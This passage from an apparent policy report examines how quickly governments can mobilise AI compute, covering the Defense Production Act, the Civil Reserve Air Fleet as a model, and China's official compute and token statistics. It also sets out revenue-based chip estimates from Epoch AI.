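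10 × (t − 30) = t − 3,

which gives t = 33. The large state overtakes only on day 33, although it has ten times the capacity. In a crisis that lasts three weeks, its compute contributes nothing. In a war that lasts a year, it produces more than nine times as much as the small state, and the late start hardly matters.

A state can use the same arithmetic to decide how to spend. If the large state doubled its capacity to 20 units a day, it would overtake on about day 31 instead of day 33. If it prepared its connections and cut its latency to 14 days, it would overtake on about day 15. For a short crisis, a few encrypted links would therefore be a much better purchase than a second set of data centres.

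Cumulative output is the right comparison for work that builds up, such as searching a backlog of intercepted messages or designing a drug. Defending networks against an attack in progress depends instead on the rate of output at the time, and by that measure the large state leads as soon as its chips come online. In practice, a government has some capacity of its own from the start and gains the rest in stages. A schedule of how much is available after one day, one week and one month would therefore be more informative than a single latency figure.

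### The Defense Production Act

The main American law for redirecting industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War. Its Title I lets the president require companies to perform government contracts ahead of all others. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, compares this to jumping a queue, with the government getting the same product as an AI company's other customers, but first. Agencies regularly use this power for defence purchases, including software and IT services, and its legality is well established. If the government only wanted more of a service that a company already sells, the authority step could be short.

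Title I also lets the president compel companies to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities as he sees fit. These powers matter more for large-scale mobilisation, because a government would use them to divide scarce chips between the armed forces, hospitals and everyone else. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. But Rozenshtein cites the former military judge James Baker, who found that presidents have barely used it since, so nobody knows how courts would rule on it.

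On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, if it did not accept the Pentagon's terms by 27 February. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) reports that the Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without human involvement. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told AP that no government had ever used the Act to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service.

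The dispute was about permitted uses, not a shortage of chips, but almost any mobilisation would raise the same legal question of whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one. Under the regulations, a company can normally reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks that Claude without its contractual restrictions could count as either, and that a Claude retrained to remove its safety limits looks much more like a new product. Adapting a commercial model to run on an isolated military network might raise the same problem.

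He expects that a company in Anthropic's position would obey under protest, because the Act has criminal penalties, and immediately ask a court to suspend the order, which courts can sometimes do within days. If a court suspended the order for two weeks and all other work stopped in the meantime, the 30-day example would take 44 days and the prepared version would take 28 instead of 14. But Baker notes that the availability of a power can produce agreement without anyone invoking it, and a voluntary deal would avoid the court delay.

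The powers are also temporary. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years or months, and it let the authorities lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though the law firm Haynes Boone argues that they could probably still place priority orders under certain contracts they had already awarded. The Act was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap budget law that Donald Trump signed that month extended it (The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026)). The authority step would have taken longer in an emergency in the autumn of 2025 than in one a few months earlier, even with the same chips in the country.

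A bill in Congress would renew the Act until 2031 but allow the president to use its priority powers only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The change would add little time in a war, since a president can declare an emergency within hours. It would matter more in a period of rising tension, when a declaration might alarm the other side.

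Cooperation under the Act can be slower than compulsion. In June 2026, during a war with Iran that had used up many American missiles, Trump invoked a section that lets companies and the government form voluntary agreements. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the industrial base, said he had been working to launch such an agreement since around September (CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing as Iran war*). He had therefore spent about nine months preparing a forum in which companies can discuss supply problems. The work began in peacetime, so an emergency would presumably speed it up, but two days looks optimistic for an authority step that needs many companies to cooperate.

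### The Civil Reserve Air Fleet as a model

Mobilising compute would need an arrangement like the one US airlines already have with the military. Under the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, airlines pledge aircraft by contract to carry troops and cargo when the military runs short of its own planes. Until then, the aircraft fly ordinary commercial routes. Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet* describes three stages of activation: one for minor regional crises and disaster relief, one for a major war and one for national mobilisation. Airlines must have aircraft and crews ready within 24 to 72 hours of receiving a task, depending on the stage.

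In August 2021 the Civil Reserve Air Fleet had 450 aircraft from 24 airlines. Airlines in the international part of the fleet must pledge at least 40% of their suitable aircraft and keep four crews for each one, according to the 521st Air Mobility Operations Wing's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. In return, members can bid for the military's peacetime charter business. Military inspectors visit each airline to check its aircraft, training and maintenance before it receives a contract, and officials review the airline every six months.

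The government has rarely activated the fleet. It did so for the Gulf War in 1990 and 1991 and for the Iraq war in 2002 and 2003 (Aviation Today, 2021). In August 2021 the Department of Defense called up 18 aircraft from six airlines, about 4% of the fleet, for the evacuation of Afghanistan (Department of Defense, 2021). The Pentagon considers activation only when volunteers cannot meet the need, so compulsion is mostly a backup to a commercial relationship with the airlines.

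A computing version could work in the same way. Cloud companies would pledge a share of their chips, install secure connections in advance, and agree on which customers to displace first. The authority step would shrink to activating a signed contract. The government would not have to buy chips that sit idle while they quickly go out of date.

Lehane wants a different solution, a dedicated government supply. His example is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3 model for national security research. A dedicated machine has no customers to move off it and already has a secure connection. Los Alamos announced the launch in August 2025, about four months after OpenAI released o3 to the public. Announcement dates are a rough guide, and nobody was in a hurry, but the gap suggests that installing and testing a model can take a while even when the hardware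 is already in place. A government could also have both, with a small dedicated supply for the first days and a reserve fleet for the weeks after.

The airline model has some weaknesses when applied to compute. The 24 to 72 hours run from when the airline receives its task to when the aircraft and crew are ready. OpenAI's measure starts earlier, at the policy decision, and in its stricter sense ends later, when users have what they need. An airliner also needs little modification to carry soldiers, whereas a commercial data centre needs a good deal of preparation before it can process secrets. Charter flights are attractive to airlines with spare seats, but a cloud company that can already sell all its computing capacity would want a much better incentive.

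Air Mobility Command also gives airlines a right of refusal based on operational risk. A pilot's judgement that a runway is too dangerous is fairly easy to respect. An AI company might claim a similar right to refuse uses of its model that it considers unsafe, as Anthropic did. A reserve contract for compute would have to settle the permitted uses before a crisis. Otherwise, the parties would argue about them at the testing step instead of the authority step.

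### China's mobilisation law and computing network

China has broader legal powers, at least on paper. Its National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, allows the state to requisition civilian resources after a decision to mobilise if its own reserves fall short. Organisations and individuals must comply, and the state must compensate them for losses. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally decides whether to mobilise. When a direct threat requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act at once and inform the Standing Committee at the same time. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the original Defense Production Act also allowed the US government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

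China is also trying to connect its data centres. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme, launched in 2022, designates eight hubs and moves computing work from the crowded coast to inland provinces with cheaper power. In December 2023 the National Development and Reform Commission (China's planning agency) and other agencies published a plan for a national integrated computing network. The plan called for the hubs to receive at least 60% of new computing capacity by the end of 2025. It also set targets for network delay in demonstration areas of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between hubs.

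These delays are the time a signal takes to cross the network, which has little to do with mobilisation latency. A network with a delay of 20 milliseconds could still take a month to mobilise if nobody had decided whose work to interrupt. Chinese data centres also use both Nvidia chips and domestic ones such as Huawei's. The two kinds need different software, so a program that runs at one hub may need rewriting before it runs at another.

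The law and the network plan show that China has claimed the right to requisition computing and intends to make it easier to share. Neither gives a time from order to output. A convincing demonstration would be an exercise in which a government user received a stated number of chips at several hubs, ran a realistic task on them, and published how long it took. An authoritarian state would probably be faster at the authority step, but that step takes only 2 of the 30 days in the worked example, and the law does not speed up data transfers or make incompatible software work.

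### How long new capacity takes

Construction times vary a lot with the starting point. Elon Musk's company xAI says it built its first cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It used an existing factory and brought in gas turbines for part of the power, and environmental groups complained that it was running them without the necessary air permits. At OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, construction began in June 2024 and the first buildings were running by September 2025, about 15 months later. Even xAI's 122 days is four times the latency in the redirection example.

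A developer can order the chips, the building and its power supply at the same time, so again the slowest one determines the wait. Suppose the chips for a new site take 9 months, the building takes 14, and permits and a grid connection take 30, followed by 3 months of installation. The site would open after 33 months, and halving the wait for chips would not change that. If on-site gas turbines could supply the power after 10 months, the total would fall to 17 months, because the building would then be the slowest part.

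The two leading countries may face different bottlenecks. If Dunnmon and colleagues are right that the United States is short of grid connections and China is short of advanced chips, an American emergency programme should concentrate on power and permits. A Chinese programme could build data centres and power lines very quickly and still have too few chips to use them fully.

A priority order under the Defense Production Act could move the government to the front of Nvidia's queue, though only by making other customers wait. In November 2026 The Washington Post reported that Pentagon officials had discussed using the Act to make Nvidia shift more production to military projects, as leverage in a dispute over who should run the company. A Pentagon official denied that these discussions took place (Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law to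 restore*). Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said the law does not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts, according to Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

Title III of the Act provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. In April 2026 Trump used it for natural gas pipelines, processing and storage, which could eventually ease the power shortage. But the sums are small compared with private investment. The Congressional Research Service reports that the fund behind Title III can carry over at most $750 million of uncommitted money a year, and that the Pentagon asked for about $30 billion for the Act in its 2027 budget. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimate that the largest American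 technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2% of the country's GDP.

With spending at $670 billion a year, a government that needs compute quickly might do better to take over a nearly finished site than to build its own. OpenAI's Stargate plan put the price of 10 gigawatts of data centres at $500 billion, or $50 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the annual spending pays for roughly one new gigawatt every month, although some of this capacity will be abroad and sites open some time after the money is spent. A government that could claim each new site as it opened would get a large and growing supply without building any data centres itself. Its latency would then depend mainly on the steps needed to redirect the compute.

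### Measuring a delay

The most direct method is to run an exercise at a site chosen with little warning and time how long it takes for the users to get useful output. This need not be very expensive. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, taking 100,000 of them away from customers for a day costs $4.8 million in lost rent. Preparation and annoyed customers would add to that. Several exercises would be better than one, because a company that knows the date can have its best engineers on duty and its customers already moved.

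Contracts and audits are cheaper than a full drill. A contract can set a response time and a penalty for missing it, and auditors can check that the equipment is installed, that the staff have their clearances and that a test transfer runs at the promised speed. The government could also time the steps separately and combine them with the formula, as long as it checks that they don't depend on the same people. Airline inspections are roughly similar, since they test whether a carrier is fit to respond without calling up its fleet. American officials have a legal way to get the information. In an order that Trump later rescinded, the Biden administration used Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. A similar order could make them report how quickly they can free their chips.

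Measuring mobilisation latency works much better for a government assessing itself than for one assessing a rival. An exercise that takes 14 days proves that a country can mobilise in 14 days, but the country might be able to do it in five if the participants went slowly on purpose. An honest exercise can therefore show a government planning its own defence that it is fast enough, but no exercise can establish the shortest possible time, which a rival worried about a surprise would want to know.

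Most of the delay in mobilising existing chips comes from laws, contracts and missing equipment, and a government can deal with all of these quietly and in advance. In the worked example, the latency fell from 30 days to 14 without any additional chips, so an inspector who counted the chips before and after would have found no change. Breakout time has less of this problem because the centrifuges set a physical minimum.

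Satellite images would also show little of this preparation. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, but an encrypted military link needs only a few boxes in a locked room, and a bank's equipment would look much the same. Signed contracts would not show up at all. A government could also run military work on part of a commercial site all year round, making the latency for that part zero. Rivals might therefore achieve more by banning a specific preparation, such as military network equipment at declared civilian sites, than by exchanging estimates of latency in days. However, the host could easily remove such small equipment before a visit.

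## Official national figures from the OECD and China

No government can look up how its AI computing capacity compares with a rival's. *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compiles statistics on its members, found that no country had sufficient data on its own capacity. China is not a member, but it publishes national totals for its computing capacity and for the tokens its AI services process, so its figures are a good test of how useful an official count can be.

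### The OECD's blueprint

The OECD wanted governments to know how much AI compute they have, how much they need, and how they compare with other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, an earlier article by Saurabh Mishra and Keith Strier, claimed that no government leader could answer these questions. Mishra and Strier had surveyed 40 national AI plans and found that, on average, only 269 of about 23,200 words were about compute. Strier co-chaired the OECD's expert group on compute while he was a vice president at Nvidia, which would benefit if governments decided they were short of chips. That is a stronger reason to be wary of advice to invest more in compute than of the finding that the data were missing.

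The blueprint divides a national plan into capacity, effectiveness and resilience. Capacity is how much compute is available and in use, now and in the future. Effectiveness is whether the country can make good use of it, which depends on skilled people, laws, innovation and affordable access. Resilience covers security, sovereignty and environmental sustainability. National inference compute measures only capacity. Compute mobilisation latency belongs mostly under effectiveness, because it depends heavily on laws and staff.

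One of several obstacles the OECD met in measuring compute capacity was that governments have no common rule for counting compute that crosses borders. If an American company runs 50,000 chips in Ireland for German customers, all three countries could count them, and adding up the national figures would then give a world total of 150,000 chips.

AI is also hard to separate from other computing. One large cloud company estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, and that about 40% of that AI spending went on ordinary processors, which a count of specialised chips would have missed. These estimates predate the boom in chatbots, so the shares have probably changed a lot.

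Many organisations don't know their own AI compute capacity, so a statistical office cannot calculate a national total by adding up their figures. The OECD surveyed people with some expertise in AI compute and received 118 complete responses. Of these respondents, 27% said that their organisation measured its capacity, 22% said that it used some metrics irregularly, 31% said that it did not measure capacity, and 20% did not know whether it did.

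The OECD has since looked at the availability of cloud computing for AI by country. This is easier to measure, because cloud companies advertise which chips customers can rent and where. But these listings show only that a country has some chips for rent, not how many, and they leave out the chips that companies keep for themselves.

### China's capacity totals

About once a quarter, China's industry ministry announces the country's "intelligent computing" capacity, its term for computing suited to AI. The capacity is given in EFLOPS (exaflops), or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The June total was 2,185 EFLOPS, for which the ministry specified FP16, a 16-bit number format (Zhou and Tang (2026), in *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*).

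The table adds totals for June 2025, from Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), and for March 2026, from Huang's *《駐京專電》工信部：正開展算電協同政策研究和標準制定* (2026). Both are also in FP16. The December total comes from a different agency, the National Data Administration, as reported in Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). The September 2025 value is calculated from the ministry's growth rate of 146%.

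| End of | Capacity (EFLOPS) | Increase over the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 266 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 536 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 292 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 303 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 407 |

China may have installed twice as many chips in the last quarter of 2025 as in the quarter before. The reported increase could also have occurred because the two agencies count differently, or because officials found chips that were already running. According to Huang, the ministry said in April 2026 that it still had to extend its automated monitoring to all computing facilities. Better coverage raises the total even if no one installs a chip, and the published figures do not show how much of the increase came from better coverage and how much from new chips.

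A market estimate is similar in size to the official total. IDC, an American research company, and Inspur, a Chinese technology firm, put China's intelligent computing at 2,576.5 EFLOPS for 2026, up 87.9% (Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* (2026)). That implies about 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official total. IDC's earlier projection for the end of 2025, which Tao cites, was 1,037. Because the estimate for 2025 rose by about a third in about a year, it provides some check on the official total's order of magnitude, but not on much more.

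None of these totals shows how much of the capacity is in use. The ministry reported that 71.4% of the rack space in the country's computing facilities was occupied in June 2026. But an occupied rack can hold idle chips, and the percentage includes ordinary servers, so this figure cannot be used as the utilisation factor in the formula for national inference compute.

The data administration has published one figure relevant to mobilisation, the amount of compute its national platform can schedule. According to Global Times, the platform monitors 1,129 facilities and can schedule work on 110 EFLOPS, for purposes that include scientific research and government services. That is about 7% of total capacity at the end of 2025. For a government that needs compute quickly, this share is more relevant than the total, although Global Times does not say how long it would take to make that compute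 available.

### Converting exaflops into other units

Converting the September total into H100-equivalents is simple, because the H100's peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is also a 16-bit figure:

2,592 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 2.6 million H100-equivalents.

This assumes that the September total is in FP16, like the June one, and that the facilities report the ordinary theoretical peak speeds of their chips. Nvidia also advertises a peak about twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. If every facility reported peaks of this kind, the announced total would equal only 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

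Even a correct conversion to H100-equivalents can mislead about capacity for inference (running finished models). The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, has only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200, but it reads from memory very quickly. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, these chips would add 1.5 million H100-equivalents to China's inference capacity, more than six times the 224,000 above.

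Comparisons with supercomputers need a much bigger adjustment. The Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations in a test called Linpack. The test uses 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than AI needs. Multiplying more precise numbers takes a chip's circuits more work, just as multiplying two four-digit numbers by hand takes sixteen small multiplications while multiplying two one-digit numbers takes one. The ratio between 16-bit and 64-bit speed varies from chip to chip, and designers of AI chips have little reason to devote circuits to 64-bit work.

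The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), originally from the South China Morning Post, first compares China's 1,882 EFLOPS of March 2026 with the Chinese machines on the Top500 without adjusting for the Top500's standard. The article later says that the total would fall to "roughly 120 to 230 exaflops" by that standard. It gives no source or method for this range, which matches 1,882 divided by about 16 and about 8. This adjustment reduces the gap from 6,000 times to about 400 to 700 times.

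The adjusted range still isn't comparable with a Top500 score, because the list ranks machines by the speed they achieve on the Linpack test, while the Chinese total presumably adds up peak speeds. If the chips achieved 70% of their peak (an invented but reasonable share), the range would fall again, to between 84 and 161 exaflops. Most AI chips are in commercial data centres, whose owners have little reason to interrupt paid work to run Linpack, so the remaining gap is not all hidden computing.

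The same problem arises within China's own statistics. Hanso (2025) reports in *More Than Meets the AI* that the government aimed for 300 EFLOPS of national computing in 2025, measured in FP32, the 32-bit format. The total of 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year appears to be about five times the target. If that total was in FP16, the 16-bit format, the AI chips alone reached the target only if they were less than 5.3 times as fast in FP16 as in FP32. That ratio depends on the mix of chips.

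Finally, a total depends on which machines it includes. An earlier Chinese total, 135 EFLOPS for computing power of all kinds, comes from the *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which a Chinese state think tank wrote and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated. The general-purpose part of that total covered only servers, not personal computers or phones, and the count left out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. The American total from Dunnmon and colleagues includes laptops, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

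The OECD also cautions that ten supercomputers are not equivalent to one machine with their combined speed, because a single job cannot run across all ten. This matters a great deal for training a large model but less for inference, because separate sites can answer separate requests if each has enough linked chips to hold the model.

### Tokens used and tokens available

China also counts tokens. Its average daily use rose from 100 billion at the beginning of 2024 to 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion by late March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures in People's Daily Online's *China reports roughly 21.1 quadrillion token calls in 2025* (2026). By June it had passed 500 trillion, according to WAM's *China accelerates rollout of 'token factories' to drive AI economy* (2026).

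Two research institutes under the industry ministry also published figures for June, and they disagree. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) gives about 500 trillion tokens a day, according to Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026). CCID gives more than 175 trillion (IT Home's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026)). The gap is too large for "more than" to explain, so one institute probably counts more companies or more kinds of token than the other.

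The official definition is loose. Global Times' *China’s daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) describes tokens as the units that models process when they handle a prompt or generate a response, which suggests that the total includes both prompts and responses. A rough calculation supports this. Five hundred trillion tokens a day is 5.8 billion a second, and capacity in June was about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If all those tokens were generated output, each H100-equivalent would have to produce about 2,600 a second, even if none were training models or standing idle. Nvidia's benchmark result for chips of that generation writing answers with DeepSeek-R1 was at most 1,253 tokens a second.

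If prompts were eight times as long as answers, as in SemiAnalysis's test, each H100-equivalent would be generating only about 290 tokens of answers per second, which is quite plausible. Small models that need little computing, or chips outside China, could also explain part of the gap. China's data administration treats the measurement as unfinished, and its head, Liu Liehong, said in November 2026 that it would improve the standards for metering tokens and evaluating their quality (National Business Daily's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026)).

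Even a perfect count of tokens would measure the demand that a country's chips served, whereas national inference compute is the rate that the chips could sustain. Suppose a country can produce 6 billion tokens per second, but its customers request 5 billion per second for twelve hours during the day and 1 billion per second for twelve hours at night. Average use is 3 billion tokens per second, half the country's capacity. If customers doubled their requests at night, the average would rise by a sixth, to 3.5 billion, even though the country had added no chips.

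Estimating capacity from use therefore requires a guess about how much capacity is idle. A second ChinaTalk article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated that Chinese demand requires at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed 20% utilisation, to allow for chips in reserve, in transit or not yet online, and reached a total of 2.8 million. At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.4 million. The 2.8 million estimate is close to the 2.6 million that follows from the ministry's September total, but it is weak confirmation because it depends so heavily on the assumed utilisation.

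Use is a better guide to capacity when chips are scarce, because few of them are idle. Chips seem to have been scarce in November 2026, when the state broadcaster reported that demand for computing had soared and that supply could not catch up in the short term. Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026), which relayed the report, also described Mooncake, a system from a team led by the computer scientist Zheng Weimin. It has one group of chips process prompts and another generate the answers, which lets the same hardware serve 75% more requests. So a country that uses all its chips may still be able to increase its output.

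One official figure measures capacity in tokens. According to WAM, Beijing's first "token factory", a data centre that sells model output, can produce up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day in its first phase. If every site published such a rating for the same model and response time, the total would be close to a measure of national inference compute. The Beijing rating specifies neither the model nor the response time, and at that rate the site would account for less than 0.3% of China's reported token use.

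Prices are an unreliable way to adjust token counts for quality because they also rise when demand outstrips supply. Global Times reports that CAICT found an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese model services in 2026, compared with about 117.8 yuan on the same basis for typical foreign models. If price reflected quality, a foreign token would be worth nearly nine Chinese ones. But a seller's market had nearly doubled the average Chinese price since the second half of 2025, so a price-weighted measure of the country's AI output would have nearly doubled even if the number of tokens had not changed.

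### What an unchecked figure is worth to a rival

The United States publishes no single national figure for AI computing because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it by different standards, according to The Star. The closest figure is OpenAI's rough estimate of more than five million chips. It can't be directly compared with China's total, which is in exaflops, because the estimate doesn't specify the chips' speed.

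China's figures are still of some use to a rival. They show what the government chooses to count and roughly how fast it believes its capacity is growing, and an analyst can check them against each other, as with the tokens per chip. But the official total could be too high or too low. Tao notes that local governments use subsidies to speed up construction, which gives developers a reason to overstate what they have built. The armed forces have a reason to leave out their own computers. Without inspections, a rival cannot tell which error is larger.

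The Top500 list of supercomputers offers a precedent. Entries are voluntary, and Chinese institutions used to take part enthusiastically, according to Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders. In November 2022 China had 162 of the 500 machines and 11% of the list's total performance, while the United States had 127 machines and 44% of the performance, so the average American machine was about five times as fast.

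Part of that difference came from China leaving machines off the list. Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China had stopped submitting its most advanced machines amid rising tensions and American export controls. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* describes two Chinese systems that had already reached about an exaflop, including Tianhe-3, with a peak of 1.3 exaflops. The fastest Chinese machine on the November 2025 list was still below 0.1 exaflops.

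In June 2026, the Chinese machine LineShine entered the list in first place with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of America's El Capitan. China had not led the list since 2017 (Fortune, 2026). Anyone relying on the list would have seen China's best machine become more than twenty times as fast in seven months. The entry also provides little information about AI, because LineShine uses only general-purpose processors (The Stack, 2026).

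China could stop publishing its computing capacity in exaflops without breaking any agreement, just as it broke none when it stopped submitting its best machines to the Top500 list. When Russia stopped sending data under New START, the United States could withhold its own data in response. The Top500's organisers had no such remedy, and they continued to rank China by the machines it still chose to enter.

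## Estimating national shares from sales, customs and smuggling data

Outsiders cannot check China's official computing totals, and the United States has no official total, so outside analysts start from the companies that design AI chips. Only a few of these companies are large, and most of those report their revenue to shareholders every quarter. The research institute Epoch AI has built four datasets relevant to national shares. They estimate how many chips the designers have sold, which companies own them, which countries they ended up in, and how much computing power sits in known clusters (large groups of linked chips at one site).

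### From revenue to chips

The calculation for Nvidia is the simplest. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, apply this to each quarter and each type of chip:

chips sold = revenue from AI computing × share from that type ÷ average price

Nvidia publishes the revenue, which was $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. An estimated 95% to 99% of it comes from hardware, and the rest from software and cloud services. The share for each chip type comes mostly from remarks by Nvidia's managers to investors. Prices come from press reports and analysts, and they vary with order size. The hardware revenue is therefore close to exact, the split by chip type is a reasonable estimate, and the prices are rough.

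In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. You et al. attribute about $126 billion of revenue to that generation. At $25,000 each, this would be 5 million chips, a million more than Huang's figure. At $30,000 each it would be 4.2 million, which is much closer to his figure. Two plausible prices therefore give totals that differ by 800,000 chips, even for the best-documented chip on the market.

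The other designers disclose less. AMD's accounts combine sales of AI chips and ordinary processors, so You and colleagues estimate its AI chip sales, at $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025. If these were all MI350X chips at $22,000 to $25,000 each, AMD sold between 68,000 and 109,000 of them.

Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them from its partner Broadcom. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. About 65% of that came from custom AI chips and perhaps 90% of those went to Google, which makes roughly $12 billion. Neither company publishes a price per chip, so You and colleagues estimate what each chip costs to make and add Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for

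$1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = $2,500.

They consider any margin from 50% to 65% plausible, which gives prices from $2,000 to about $2,860. Google's spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from its data centres. Two campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, hold about 1.3 million of them. The paper puts this at about half of all Trainium2s in use, and so estimates a total of 2 to 3 million. It describes its Amazon figures as its least reliable.

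Huawei matters most for China's share, and for Huawei, You et al. combine other analysts' estimates, which disagree. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older 910B chip and 653,000 of the newer 910C, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department gave only 200,000 Huawei AI chips in total, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. You et al. settle on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, worth 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. At the same conversion rates, Bernstein's figures would be worth about 390,000 and the Commerce Department's at most about 150,000. The range looks too narrow because it excludes both of these estimates and mostly reflects confidence that SemiAnalysis is right.

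Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on peak speed in 8-bit calculations. The conversions of China's official totals used 16-bit speed, but most chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the choice of precision rarely changes the ratio between two chips. In most of the 90% ranges in Epoch's dataset, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The dataset counts chips when they are delivered, which can be weeks or months before they are running. It covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out smaller Chinese designers.

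The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the first world total in January 2026, and the total has grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold a year in 2023. Emberson's earlier *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grew at that rate throughout 2026, it would reach about 52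 million by the end of the year.

### From chips to owners

The owners dataset divides the same chips among companies. Epoch AI bases the division on disclosures by chipmakers and their customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending and data-centre sizes. It defines ownership informally. For example, when a data centre has several owners, it may attribute all the chips to the technology company involved. It puts a significant minority of the world's chips in a category called "Other".

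Export controls make China's legal purchases relatively easy to identify. Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 for the Chinese market, so nearly all of them went to Chinese companies, as did nearly all of Huawei's chips. On this basis, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five largest American owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) together owned more than 70%.

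Estimating China's share of computing power from revenue would greatly overstate it. The H20 made up about 13% of Nvidia's AI computing revenue while its export was legal, from February 2024 to April 2025. But China paid almost $18 billion for H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $82,000 each, when an H100 cost about $25,000. If the rest of the revenue had come from H100s sold at that price, China's 13% of revenue would have corresponded to only about 4% of the computing power.

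A government that uses these ranges to compare two rivals can misread an overlap between them. Suppose the world total is between 8 and 12 million, and countries A and B are known to have 55% and 45% of it. A then has 4.4 to 6.6 million and B has 3.6 to 5.4 million. A is ahead whatever the total is, even though the ranges overlap. Epoch AI makes the same point about companies, because its ranges combine uncertainty about the total with uncertainty about each owner's share. If the two countries' totals came from separate evidence, the same overlap would leave open which country was ahead.

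### From customs records to countries

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a third dataset, by Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, which covers where chips are located rather than who owns them. It combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself.

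An estimate of this kind has to work out, for each country,

chips in the country = imports + domestic production − exports.

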